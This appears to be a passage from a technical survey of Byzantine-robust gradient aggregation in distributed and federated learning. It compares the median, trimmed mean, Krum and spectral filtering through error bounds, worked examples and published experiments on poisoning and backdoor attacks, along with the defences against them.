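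The bounds depend on the dimension d through their constants. The total variance is the sum of the variances of all d coordinates, and in Yin and colleagues' regression example it grows in proportion to d. Zhu and colleagues criticise the bounds for this dependence on d. They also argue that real gradients are unlikely to meet the conditions on skewness and tails, which are hard to check.

*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the dependence on d explicitly and adds a theorem for a spectral filter. The theorem allows up to a quarter of the participants to be corrupted and assumes that gradients have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Zhu and colleagues assume only that the variance is bounded in every direction.

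The table compares the two sets of results. The last column uses an earlier example with 1,000 participants (100 of them corrupted), 400 examples per participant and 400 parameters. It ignores constants and logarithms, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Rule and source | Assumption about honest gradients | Order of the error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, Yin and colleagues | Bounded skewness | ε√(d/k) + d/√(nk) + √d/k | 0.78 |
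| Trimmed mean, Yin and colleagues | Exponential tails | εd/√k + d/√(nk) | 2.6 |
| Filter, Yin and colleagues | Gaussian-like tails | √(ε/k) + √(d/(nk)) | 0.05 |
| Median or trimmed mean, Zhu and colleagues | Bounded variance | √(εd/k + d²/(nk)) | 0.71 |
| Filter, high tolerance, Zhu and colleagues | Bounded variance | √(ε/k + d²/(nk)) | 0.63 |
| Filter with bucketing, Zhu and colleagues | Bounded variance | √(ε/k + d/(nk)) | 0.04 |

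With bucketing, the server randomly divides the updates into groups, then filters the group averages. This version matches the best possible rate under bounded variance, apart from a logarithmic factor.

In the "high tolerance" row, the filter's guarantee holds for any corruption below one half, but the filter barely improves on the median in this example. Its corruption term is far smaller than the median's, but a sampling term with d² outweighs it. That sampling term comes from the proof, which has to cover all parameter values that training might reach. Getting a better sampling term requires different filter settings, and with those settings Zhu and colleagues could not show that the filter still tolerates corruption up to one half. They leave open whether one method can achieve the best rate and the highest tolerance with little computation.

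The bound in the table for the trimmed mean is probably loose too. Its corruption term grows as d, whereas the trimmed mean's bias, as calculated above for Gaussian gradients at a single parameter setting, grows as √d.

The 2018 theorem for the median also has a condition that rules out most neural networks. Besides a limit on skewness, it requires

ε + √(d · log(…)/(n(1 − ε))) < ½

where the logarithm depends on the amount of data and the size of the parameter region. This means more than four times as many participants as parameters, even before the logarithm. A model with a million parameters would need over four million participants, and the 1,000 participants in the example are too few for 400 parameters.

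For non-convex losses, bias also gives an attacker a way to stop training early. The true gradient is small near a saddle point, so the attacker can use the remaining bias to turn the aggregate back towards the saddle, making it look like a minimum. Yin and colleagues (2019) counter this by randomly perturbing the parameters. If the aggregate is always within Δ of the true gradient, their method finds a point where the true gradient has norm at most 4Δ and the loss curves downwards only slightly. The method works with any of the three rules, but a larger Δ weakens both parts of the guarantee.

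### Measured losses under attack

The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean can work well against simple corruption. Yin and colleagues divided MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits among 40 simulated machines. On 5% of the machines, they replaced every label y with 9 − y, so those machines computed gradients from wrong labels. For a multi-class logistic regression model, plain averaging reached 88.0% test accuracy without corruption and 76.8% with it. With the same corruption, the median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%. However, the corrupted machines did not adapt to either defence.

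Zhu and colleagues tested stronger attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They trained a small convolutional network with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. The attacks included two designed to defeat Krum and the trimmed mean, three that plant backdoors and one that tries to turn the average update against the true gradient. The spectral filter and a close relative called No-Regret, which lowers weights gradually and caps the weight of any single update, performed consistently well. Every other rule in the main comparison failed against at least one attack:

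- The trimmed mean failed against the attack designed for it and against one of the backdoor attacks, called model poisoning.
- The median failed against model poisoning.
- Krum lost accuracy under the attack designed for it, and was usually less accurate than the others elsewhere.

With 1,000 participants, Krum fell further behind the other rules even without an attack. This fits its design, since the other rules benefit from combining more updates and Krum still returns only one of them.

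In a separate MNIST test, the filter and No-Regret worked with up to 40% malicious participants. No-Regret failed at 50%, where honest participants are no longer a majority and no rule can be reliable.

These results support spectral filtering, but the experiments did not test the version that has the dimension-free guarantee. Computing the top singular direction for the whole network took too much computation, so Zhu and colleagues filtered the gradients in blocks of 1,000 parameters (a later section explains the weakness of this shortcut). They also fixed the variance bound at 10⁻⁵ for most attacks and 10⁻⁴ for one. The bucketing version has the best proven rate but did worse than the plain filter.

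Sever did not stop the model poisoning attack on MNIST when Zhu and colleagues applied it to participants' updates. This was one attack on one dataset, but it suggests that good results for filtering in every round do not necessarily carry over to filtering at convergence.

Attackers can also search for the most damaging update that a particular rule will accept. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr built attacks this way in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021). The attacker averages the honest updates it knows, picks a harmful direction, such as the opposite of that average, and moves as far in that direction as the defence allows. They tested the attacks on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which participants' data differ. When the server used the trimmed mean, the attacks reduced accuracy two to three times as much as earlier attacks did. When it used the median, they reduced accuracy four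 to 18 times as much.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compared existing robust rules with their own spectral defence, divide-and-conquer (described in a later section). They report that divide-and-conquer cut the largest loss of accuracy under attack from 36.8 to 6.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 images with one network, from 11.6 to 1.8 points on the Purchase shopping records, and from 4.4 to 1.9 points on MNIST. The attacks included one tailored to the new defence, which makes the comparison more convincing.

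### When the simpler rules are the better choice

The median and trimmed mean need little computation and are easy to run. With 100 participants and a million parameters, sorting every coordinate takes roughly 700 million comparisons, while 25 rounds of power iteration take about 5 billion multiplications. A server can also split the coordinates among machines that don't need to communicate until the end.

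The published running times for the filter make the gap look much wider. Choudhary and colleagues list one that grows with εnd³, and Zhu and colleagues list one that grows with εn²d³. Both are far longer than the running time of power iteration or of the faster filter by Dong and colleagues.

The median also has no parameters to set, whereas the filter depends on a good value for σ². The trimmed mean needs only an upper bound on ε. If the bound is too low, some corrupted values remain, and if it is too high, the rule discards more honest values than necessary.

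The median and the trimmed mean are also useful when there are few participants. A filter has to estimate a direction in d dimensions, and with 20 participants and a million parameters, some directions will look suspicious by chance. The median needs only enough values in each coordinate. On clean Gaussian data, however, its sampling error is about 25% larger than the mean's.

Coordinate-wise rules also do well when the corruption affects few coordinates. If 5% of the gradients are corrupted in only s coordinates, the median's bias is 0.066√s, whatever the total number of parameters. For s = 10, the bias is 0.21, well below the 0.76 that the filter in the earlier table could miss.

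Krum, by contrast, is weak against this kind of corruption. In 400 dimensions, two honest gradients with variance 1 in every coordinate are typically 28 apart. A corrupted gradient that equals the honest mean except for an error of 20 in one coordinate is also about 28 from each honest gradient, so distances do not distinguish it from an honest one. Bulyan, a rule by El Mhamdi and colleagues that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe, tries to fix this by selecting gradients as Krum does and then taking their trimmed mean. Its guarantee requires at least 4q + 3 participants when q are malicious, so it tolerates slightly less than a quarter.

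### How much of the √d advantage is real

Recent theory often compares these defences with a single number that does not mention d. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, use a definition under which a rule is robust with coefficient ν if, for every set S of n − q gradients,

‖output − mean of S‖² ≤ ν · (average squared distance of the gradients in S from their mean)

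In particular, this limits the bias when S is the honest set. For small q, the trimmed mean's coefficient is about 6q/n, and no rule can have a coefficient below about q/n. The listed coefficients stay near 4 for the geometric median and 6 for Krum, even when very few gradients are corrupted. Gaucher and colleagues propose a rule that pulls distant gradients closer instead of discarding them and has a coefficient of about 2q/n.

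By this measure, the new rule is close to optimal and the trimmed mean is within a constant factor. But the average squared distance on the right is the total variance, which is dσ² if honest gradients vary equally in every direction. Even the best possible coefficient then gives an error limit of about σ√(εd). With 5% corruption in 400 dimensions, the limit is about 4.7σ. Gaucher and colleagues acknowledge that the definition obscures the role of dimension and that an error independent of dimension is possible. They extend their analysis to rules that achieve it.

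The two claims of optimality are compatible because they refer to different worst cases. If honest gradients vary only along one line, the total variance equals the largest variance in any direction, and no rule can do better than about σ√ε, so a spectral filter has no advantage in the order of its error. If the gradients vary equally in all directions, the total variance is d times the largest variance, and the filter's error limit is smaller by a factor of √d.

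Most cases lie between these extremes, and the advantage in the bounds is roughly

√(total variance / largest variance in any direction)

A filter's gain over the median and the trimmed mean depends on the square root of the total gradient variance divided by the largest variance in any one direction. For 400 equally variable directions, this square root is 20. If a single direction holds half of the total variance, it is only 1.4, however many parameters the model has. Gradients in deep networks often have a few high-variance directions because of differences between classes, so √d, where d is the number of parameters, can greatly overstate the gain.

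Differences between honest participants also limit how much corruption any rule can tolerate. Gaucher and colleagues assume that the average squared distance between honest participants' gradients and their mean is at most G² + B²‖mean‖², where G and B measure how much the participants' data differ. Under this assumption, no method can guarantee a useful result if the corrupted share exceeds 1/(2 + B²). This limit is 50% when B = 0 and 10% when B² = 8. The tolerances in the table below assume that honest participants draw their data from the same distribution.

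| Rule | Bias, Gaussian coordinates | Bias, only variance bounded | Computing cost | What the defender must know | Corruption tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | σε√d | Up to about σ√d if values are skewed | About nd | Nothing | Below 1/2 |
| Trimmed mean | σε√(d log(1/ε)) | σ√(εd) | About nd | Upper limit on ε | Up to β, which must be below 1/2 |
| Geometric median | σε√d | At least σ√(εd) | About nd | Nothing | Below 1/2 |
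| Krum | σ√d, even with no attack | σ√d, even with no attack | n²d | Upper limit on the number corrupted | Just below 1/2 |
| Spectral filter | σ√ε, or σε√log(1/ε) with known covariance | σ√ε | About nd per round of power iteration | σ², and in some versions ε | About 3% in Sever's proof, 1/4 to 1/2 in others |

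## Failure when honest gradients vary widely or samples are few

A spectral filter finds corruption only if the corrupted gradients add more variance than anything else in the data. Ordinary training data can violate this condition even without a clever attacker.

### Naturally large singular values

Diakonikolas and colleagues say Sever's main assumption is that the top singular value is small. This assumption appeared to hold on their datasets, but they note that real data often have a few large singular values and many small ones.

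Suppose the honest gradients in the 400-dimensional example have a variance of 10 in one direction instead of 1, and the corrupted shift of 5 is perpendicular to that direction. The corruption still raises the variance along the shift to 2.19, but v now points in the direction with variance 10, so honest and corrupted gradients both score about 10 on average. Removing the 2,000 highest scorers deletes about 1,900 honest gradients and 100 corrupted ones, which is no better than deleting at random. The filter would have to delete about 40% of the gradients, including about 15,000 honest ones, before the variance along v fell to 2.19 and v could turn toward the corruption.

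A higher stopping threshold prevents these deletions but lets more corruption through. The honest variance bound covers every direction, so σ² is now at least 10. Even with a threshold of exactly 10, a tight cluster of 5% of the gradients can lie 13.8 units from the honest mean in a direction where honest gradients vary little, and move the average by 0.69. If the honest variance and the threshold were both 1, the cluster could move the average by at most 0.05, ignoring sampling noise.

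Neural networks typically have several such directions. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, found that about 20 directions dominated the covariance of gradient noise in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 images. These directions closely matched those in which the loss curves most steeply. Nicolas, Maouche and colleagues (2025), in *DOME*, link the gradient covariance to a part of the loss curvature that has on the order of C² unusually large eigenvalues for C classes, about C of which are much larger than the rest. With ten classes, that means roughly 100 unusually large eigenvalues even without an attack, including about 10 very large ones.

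Nicolas and colleagues also found that removing the dominant directions from each training step had little effect on learning, even though those directions held most of the gradient's length. Much of the useful progress therefore seems to happen in the remaining directions, where filtering along v does not detect corruption. Centring each class separately, as Sever does, removes the differences between class averages but not the large variation within classes.

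### Several directions and whitening

Adding up the squared projections on the top k singular directions, instead of using only the first, helps little unless the filter also divides each squared projection by the variance along its direction. The table shows what happens in the modified example when each rule removes its 2,000 highest-scoring gradients.

| Score | Corrupted removed | Honest removed |
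|---|---|---|
| Top direction only | 100 | 1,900 |
| Sum over the top two directions | 430 | 1,570 |
| Sum over the top two, each divided by its variance | 1,640 | 360 |

The benefit shrinks as the number of directions k grows, because each one adds noise to the score. Dividing by the variances leaves a gap of about 10 between the average scores of corrupted and honest gradients. With k = 100, enough to cover the outliers of a ten-class network, honest scores have a standard deviation of about 14, so the two groups' scores overlap heavily.

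Whitening rescales the data so that honest gradients have variance 1 in every direction. In the example, this would make the corrupted direction stand out again, with a variance of 2.19 against 1 elsewhere. But the rescaling has to use the covariance of the honest gradients alone. If the defender uses the covariance of all the gradients, every direction has variance 1 and the corrupted one no longer stands out. The defender therefore needs a robust estimate of the honest covariance, which means estimating 80,200 separate numbers for 400 parameters and about 5 × 10¹¹ for a million.

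Rescaling each coordinate separately takes much less computation, but it cannot remove correlations between coordinates. When Diakonikolas and colleagues rescaled the features this way in their regression tests, the error on the synthetic data fell slightly. They also suggest training a network to produce many nearly independent features, which would suit Sever better, but that training would itself have to withstand corrupted data.

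A defender could also combine filtering with the method of Nicolas and colleagues, by removing the dominant directions from all the gradients and looking for corruption in what remains. Their method stores only k vectors of length d and updates them with each batch, so it needs no d × d matrix. Nicolas and colleagues tested it for training and for compressing gradients, not against attacks. A persistent attacker could get a chosen direction added to the removed set, which would block both the attack and any honest learning along that direction.

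### Rare but honest extremes

Heavy-tailed gradients are usually moderate but occasionally very large. For example, in linear regression with Gaussian features and noise, both of variance 1, the gradient at the true parameters is the product of the features and the noise. About 84 of 38,000 honest gradients then lie more than five standard deviations from the mean along any given direction, compared with an expected 0.02 if the gradients were Gaussian.

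These extremes slow filtering with a random cut-off. Suppose the honest positions along v follow a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of heavy tails, rescaled to variance 1. The highest honest score among 38,000 is then typically around 640, while the corrupted scores reach only about 66. Nine cut-offs in ten are above every corrupted score, so those rounds remove only honest gradients. On average, a round removes about 73 corrupted and 63 honest gradients, compared with 710 and 610 before. The variance bound still holds, so the theorem still applies, but Sever needs more rounds and has to retrain after each one.

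A single long gradient can also determine v, because a gradient of length ℓ adds about ℓ²/n to the variance along its own direction. Among 40,000 gradients, an honest one about 220 units long, or 11 times the typical length, adds as much variance as all 2,000 corrupted gradients together. The filter then uses a round to remove it, and if there are many such gradients, v may align with one after another.

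Prasad and colleagues treat heavy tails and arbitrary outliers as separate problems and use a different gradient estimator for each. A standard tool for heavy tails is median-of-means, which divides the gradients into random groups, averages each group and takes a median of the averages. With heavy-tailed data, the average of n values can have an error of about σ√(1/(nδ)) with probability δ. Median-of-means reduces this to about σ√(log(1/δ)/n). When δ is 0.001, the factor multiplying σ/√n falls from about 32 to 2.6, ignoring constants.

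Median-of-means is much weaker against corruption, because one bad gradient can distort the average of its group. With 5% corruption and random groups of ten, about 40% of the groups contain at least one corrupted gradient. If those gradients are far from the honest ones in every coordinate, the coordinate-wise median of the group averages has a bias of about 6.2 in 400 dimensions, compared with 1.3 for the median of the individual gradients.

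Clipping shortens long gradients instead of removing them, so rare, extreme honest gradients still contribute. In centred clipping, the server subtracts a reference point from each gradient, shortens any difference longer than a radius r to length r, adds the average of the resulting differences to the reference point and repeats. However, honest and corrupted gradients are almost equally long in the original 400-dimensional example, so any radius shortens both groups by almost the same factor and nearly all of the bias remains.

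*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) proves that centred clipping is equivalent to an estimator based on the Huber loss, which limits the influence of distant updates but never eliminates it. When many participants are corrupted and honest participants' data differ widely, the remaining influence can make training fail. The paper proposes a loss that stays constant beyond a cut-off, so updates beyond it have no influence. This removes the bias from distant corrupted updates, but it also excludes any honest updates beyond the cut-off.

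### Participants with different data

Gradients from an honest minority can be indistinguishable from corrupted ones. If 5% of the gradients come from people whose data shift their gradients by 5 in one direction, they add 1.19 to the variance, the same amount as the corrupted gradients did. The filter would remove about 1,900 of those 2,000 honest gradients and shift the average almost 0.25 away from the average over everyone.

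No aggregation rule can fully avoid this problem, because the server cannot distinguish a malicious participant from an honest one with unusual data. Gaucher and colleagues quote a lower bound that holds for every distributed algorithm. For q corrupted participants out of n, there are honest losses for which the final gradient satisfies

‖gradient‖² ≥ (G²/4) · q/(n − (2 + B²)q)

where G and B are the measures of difference between participants introduced in the previous section. With 10 corrupted participants out of 100, the gradient cannot be guaranteed to fall below 0.18G if B = 0, or 0.5G if B² = 7. More training does not help.

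Data and Diggavi likewise call the κ² term in their bound for spectral filtering inevitable, even if participants compute exact gradients and send an update after every step. κ must be at least as large as every honest participant's distance from the overall average, so a single unusual participant can determine it. If 99 participants are at distance 1 and one is at distance 10, κ² is at least 100, while the average squared distance is about 2. Small local datasets also raise κ, because sampling noise makes participants look different even when their data come from the same source.

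In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) measured the effect of such differences on real medical data, covering heart disease in four hospitals, breast cancer survival in six regions and skin lesions in six centres. The tests did not include a spectral filter, but they show how other rules affect unusual participants. The table gives balanced accuracy, which counts every type of lesion equally, for the skin data when all the centres were honest and the server weighted them equally.

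| Rule | All centres | Worst-served centre |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 49.6% | 43.8% |
| Centred clipping | 49.4% | 43.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 46.5% | 39.5% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 44.3% | 37.1% |
| Geometric median | 44.2% | 37.8% |
| Krum | 23.2% | 17.7% |

The participants with the most distant updates lost influence, and they were not always small. On the skin data, the largest centre held 53% of the images but had only about half of an equal share of influence under the two medians. On the heart data, the smallest hospital, with 30 training patients, sent the most distant updates and lost influence under every robust rule tested. Reducing an unusual participant's influence can still help overall. The coordinate-wise median raised average accuracy on the heart data from 70.9% to 72.8%, and accuracy at the worst-served hospital from 66.6% to 69.8%.

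When Malkani left an honest hospital out of training, accuracy on that hospital's patients fell by up to 34 percentage points in the heart data and 42 in the skin data, depending on the hospital and the rule. A filter that repeatedly rejected an honest hospital's updates would have much the same effect.

In *SpectralKrum*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested spectral rules on CIFAR-10 images divided so unevenly that some participants saw only a few classes. With no attack, a version of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's spectral rule, divide-and-conquer, had an accuracy of 51.6% averaged over the training rounds. This was lower than the trimmed mean (55.2%) and the geometric median (57.8%), but higher than the coordinate-wise median (48.0%). The test didn't include plain averaging, so it doesn't show the full loss of accuracy from filtering.

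Letting each participant keep part of the model private can reduce this problem. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) have participants train a shared representation while each keeps its own final layer. The server applies robust aggregation only to the shared part. Their error bound has no permanent term for differences between participants, provided that one representation fits everyone's data.

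### Too few gradients to find a direction

Tripathi and colleagues' server received only ten updates per round for a model with about 10,000 parameters. With so few updates, the top singular direction can be almost pure noise.

The 400-dimensional example shows the problem if we keep 5% corruption and a shift of 5 but reduce the number of gradients from 40,000 to 100. Once centred, 100 gradients can spread over at most 99 directions. The total variance of the honest scatter is about 400, so it averages about 4 in each of those directions, even though the true variance is 1 in every direction. Some directions get more by chance, and the largest sample variance is about

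(1 + √(d/n))² = (1 + √4)² = 9

The corruption raises the true variance along its own direction only from 1 to 2.19. The filter picks the direction with the largest sample variance, which here is due to noise.

Random-matrix theory gives the exact limit. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is higher. Below a critical amount of extra variance, the eigenvalues are expected to look the same as for pure noise. Above it, one eigenvalue separates from the rest. Mathematicians call this the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. If θ is the extra variance, the corruption becomes visible only when

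θ > √(d/n)

For 100 gradients the limit is √4 = 2, above 1.19. *The Algorithmic Phase Transition in Correlated Spiked Models* (2025) explains that below the limit, the top singular direction becomes perpendicular to the true one as n and d grow.

The limit is lower than the noise peak of 9 might suggest, because v can combine a real direction with favourable noise. Above the limit, according to a formula in *Spurious Information in Large Markets* (2026), the top sample variance is

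(1 + θ)(1 + (d/n)/θ)

At θ = 2 and d/n = 4, a true variance of 3 produces a sample variance of 3 × 3 = 9, which equals the noise peak. The squared cosine of the angle between v and the true direction is (1 − (d/n)/θ²)/(1 + (d/n)/θ). It is zero at the limit and approaches 1 as n grows.

The table applies these formulas to the example, with θ = 1.19 throughout.

| Number of gradients | Largest variance from noise | Top variance with corruption | Angle between v and the shift |
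|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.0 | 9.0 | Close to 90° |
| 400 | 4.0 | 4.03 | 67° |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 43° |
| 4,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 22° |
| 40,000 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 7° |

The corruption first becomes visible at about 284 gradients, but v is not accurate until there are several thousand.

These formulas assume that n and d are both large and that honest gradients vary equally in all directions. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) states the classical result for independent Gaussian data and notes that the transition disappears as d/n approaches zero. With only 100 gradients, v can still overlap slightly with the shift by chance. Real gradients vary mostly in a few directions, which lowers the noise in the others, but v can then align with this natural variation instead of the shift.

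A better algorithm may not help. *Sparse PCA* (2024) cites a proof that, below the limit, no method can reliably detect the special direction or usefully estimate it if all directions are equally likely. That proof concerns Gaussian data, whereas the corrupted gradients here form a cluster, so we can also check whether an exhaustive search would find them. The search would compare about 75 million groups of five gradients out of 100. The ten inner products between the five corrupted gradients add up to about 250 on average, but the highest totals among honest groups reach roughly 350 by chance, so the search would usually pick the wrong group. The defender's task would be easier with extra information, such as knowing that the corruption affects only a few coordinates.

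Noise also makes the stopping rule unreliable. A threshold of 2 would work with 40,000 gradients but fails with 100, because the honest scatter then averages 4 over the directions that the gradients span. When only m gradients remain, this average is 400/m, so deleting more gradients raises it and never brings the scatter down to the threshold. Sever's threshold of 12σ² is safe with 100 gradients, but clean data would exceed it with fewer than about 66.

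Data and Diggavi account for this effect in their theorem by multiplying part of the honest variance limit by 1 + 4d/(3K), where d is the number of parameters and K is the number of participants in a round. With 100 participants, this factor is 6.3 for 400 parameters and about 13,000 for a million.

Filtering each minibatch separately is therefore often ineffective. In the 400-dimensional example, the average gradient of a 100-example batch has a sampling error of about 2, eight times the 0.25 bias from the corruption. But the sampling error changes direction from batch to batch and largely cancels out, while the steady bias does not. Averaging over 64 batches reduces the sampling error to about 0.25, the same size as the bias.

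Combining gradients from several batches makes the direction easier to find if it changes slowly. In the example, three batches of 100 are just enough to pass the limit, and 40 batches bring v to within about 22 degrees of the shift. Nicolas and colleagues use this approach for natural variation, updating their estimate of the dominant directions with each batch. Tripathi and colleagues instead build a set of trusted directions from the last 50 aggregated updates and look for new updates that lie partly outside it. With no attack, this method averaged 44.5% accuracy, compared with 51.6% for divide-and-conquer, which uses only the current updates. The two methods also select updates differently, so the use of past updates may not explain the difference in accuracy.

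### A wrong value for σ or ε

Overestimating σ lets more corruption through. Doubling the estimate quadruples the threshold of 12σ² and, in the example with 40,000 gradients, roughly doubles the bias the filter can miss, from 0.76 to 1.57.

If the estimate of σ² is too low, the filter can delete almost all the gradients. Each honest gradient in the example has a squared length of about 400, spread over 400 directions, so the variances average about 1 whichever gradients the filter keeps. If the low estimate sets the threshold at 0.75, the largest variance stays above it and the filter keeps deleting until almost no gradients are left. A cap on the total number of removals prevents this, but then the defender needs a good estimate of ε.

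An error in ε has the opposite effect on filters that remove a fixed share of the gradients, because a low estimate leaves corruption in. Suppose the true corruption is 5% and the filter removes the top share ε̂ once, where ε̂ is the defender's estimate. The original bias of 0.25 falls to about 0.11 if ε̂ is 2.5%, to below 0.02 if it is 5%, and to about 0.06 if it is 10%. At 10%, the filter deletes about 2,000 honest gradients, more from one side than the other because the corruption has shifted the centre. A low estimate is much worse if the corrupted gradients are far away. If they are 1,000 units away and the filter removes only half of them, the remaining bias is about 26.

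Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) measured both kinds of error for the trimmed mean in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*. They trained a ResNet-20 image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 participants. In half the tests, four participants sent random noise. The server set the trimming fraction to match the assumed number of corrupted participants.

| Corrupted participants | Number assumed | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, very different data |
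|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 25.7% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 4 | 75.8% | 54.6% |
| 4 | 7 | 74.0% | 43.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 80.2% | 65.6% |
| 0 | 7 | 77.9% | 43.4% |

Missing a single corrupted participant ruined the model, while overestimating the number of corrupted participants by three reduced performance by only 1.8 percentage points when participants had similar data. When their data were very different, the same overestimate reduced performance by 10.9 points, and guarding against seven attackers when there were none reduced it by 22.2 points.

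Chen and colleagues also prove that, when the assumed number q̂ is at least the true number q, the best possible guarantee on the squared gradient is proportional to G²q̂/(n − q − q̂). Raising q̂ from four to seven in their experiment multiplies this bound by 2.8. The bound is zero when all participants have the same data, which is consistent with the small drops in the first accuracy column.

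## Poisoning that moves the average only slightly

Even with accurate settings, plenty of gradients and similar honest participants, a spectral filter guarantees only a small bias. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a complete defence. An attack might barely bias any single training step and still reach a malicious goal, and they leave such attacks outside the scope of their work. The argument runs as follows:

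1. A filter limits the distance between the aggregate and the mean of the honest gradients.
2. The harm to the model depends on the direction of the shift, how often it recurs and what the model learns from it.
3. Shifts of equal length can differ in all of these respects, so a limit on length is not a limit on harm.

How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) distinguishes indiscriminate attacks, which raise the error on ordinary data, from targeted attacks, which cause errors on particular inputs. Backdoors are targeted attacks on inputs that carry a planted trigger. An indiscriminate attack has to change the model substantially, but a targeted one can leave almost all of the model's predictions unchanged.

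Limiting the bias still helps against many known attacks of both kinds, including some backdoors (a later section gives results). Lee and colleagues point out that the corrupted gradients in these attacks are often much longer than clean ones. The argument above applies to attackers who avoid making their gradients so long.

### Small shifts that repeat

In a mild version of the 400-dimensional example, 5% of the gradients shift by 0.5 in one direction, which moves the average by 0.025. In a batch of 100 gradients, the sampling error along that direction is about 0.1, but it partly cancels across batches, whereas the shift adds up. After 16 steps, the accumulated shift is as large as the typical accumulated sampling error. After 1,000 steps, it is about eight times as large.

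If the loss is strongly convex, the drift stops, because the true gradient grows as the parameters move away from the minimum until it balances the shift. For the loss ½mw² and a steady bias b, the parameter settles at a distance b/m from the minimum, with an excess loss of b²/(2m). When b is 0.025 and m is 1, the distance is 0.025 and the excess loss is about 0.0003. When m is 0.01, which makes the loss much flatter, the distance is 2.5 and the excess loss is about 0.03.

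No rule that judges each round separately can remove this error. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that for every such rule there is a strongly convex problem on which the excess loss stays at or above a constant times

εσ²/m

however long training lasts. Here σ² is the total variance of an honest gradient, which equals the honest variance bound if gradients vary in only one direction. Sever's upper limit for strongly convex losses has the same order. Karimireddy and colleagues describe the result as eventual divergence, but for any fixed m the theorem gives a constant error. The error grows without limit only as m approaches zero.

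In a neural network, a small, steady bias in the gradients can also determine which minimum training reaches. The loss (w² − 1)²/4, for example, has minima at −1 and 1. Gradient descent with small steps from w = 0.02 ends at 1. If corruption adds 0.025 to every gradient, descent from the same point ends near −1.01. The true gradient there has magnitude 0.025, so the result qualifies as an approximate critical point, even though the parameter is about two units from where it would have been. The two minima in this example are equally good, but two networks with similar losses can give quite different outputs on particular inputs.

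Repeated shifts also cause measurable damage. Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants, five of them corrupted, under an attack that hides small shifts within the spread of the honest gradients. The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum and their own rule, centred clipping, all lost significant accuracy. They did not test a spectral filter, but their theorem covers any filter that uses only the current round's gradients.

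### Averaging each participant's gradients over time

A shift that persists is easier to detect if each participant averages its gradients over many rounds. With momentum, a participant sends

mₜ = (1 − β)gₜ + βmₜ₋₁

where gₜ is its latest gradient and β is a number between 0 and 1. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) distinguishes this from ordinary momentum, which the server applies after it has combined the gradients. The difference matters because a filter can benefit only from averaging that happens before it scores the updates.

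With momentum β = 0.99, a participant averages over roughly its last 100 gradients. If the sampling errors are independent and the true gradient changes slowly, this reduces the variance of honest updates by a factor of (1 + β)/(1 − β), or 199, while a steady shift keeps its full size. In the example, the standard deviation of honest updates falls from 1 to 0.07, so a shift of 0.5 is about seven standard deviations. By the detection limit in the previous section, a filter would need about 2.8 million gradients per round to detect this shift without momentum and about 72 with it, provided that the corrupted updates have the same scatter as the honest ones.

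An attacker can respond with smaller shifts. To stay the same number of standard deviations from the honest mean, the shift has to be about 14 times smaller, which reduces the resulting bias by the same factor. The defender also has to lower the stopping threshold as the variance falls, because a filter with the old threshold would ignore even a shift that stood out clearly.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that momentum removes the permanent error when the server uses a suitable robust rule. After T steps, the average squared gradient is of order

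√((σ²/T)(1/n + ε))

apart from factors that depend on the loss and the rule. This tends to zero as T grows, although longer runs need heavier momentum. In their CIFAR-10 tests, momentum generally improved every rule, and centred clipping with momentum came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* later showed that attackers could redesign these attacks to get around centred clipping, so good results against older attacks do not settle the matter. The approach is still in use: *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) has the server combine participants' momenta with a robust rule.

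Momentum works only if the same participants return and the same ones stay corrupted. If an attacker can corrupt a different group in every round, every algorithm has the permanent error, including those with memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance to stop attackers from changing identities.

Momentum averages out sampling noise but not lasting differences between honest participants, so *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (2024) still has to assume a limit on these differences.

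In centralized training, momentum doesn't help Sever, because each example's gradient at the fitted parameters is a fixed vector with no sampling noise to average out. The variance that hides the poison comes from real differences between examples.

### Poisoned data that passes outlier detectors

Koh and colleagues measured how much damage a small amount of poisoned data can do when the defender removes outliers before training. They attacked linear support vector machines with 3% poisoned data, and each defence discarded 5% of each class. Test error rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews.

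They ran five defences separately and counted an attack as successful only if it significantly raised the error against all of them. The defences scored points by:

- distance from the class average
- distance from the class average along the line that joins the two class averages
- loss
- distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour
- a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the features.

The attacker knew the clean training data, the test set and the training method, which is more than many real attackers would know. But the attacks still worked fairly well when the defender trained with a different loss function or optimiser, except against the loss-based defence.

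Poisoned points that lie close together look normal to a detector that compares each point with its neighbours. They need not have high losses either, because the model learns to fit them. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large parameters, often made matters worse because the model then fitted the clean data less well.

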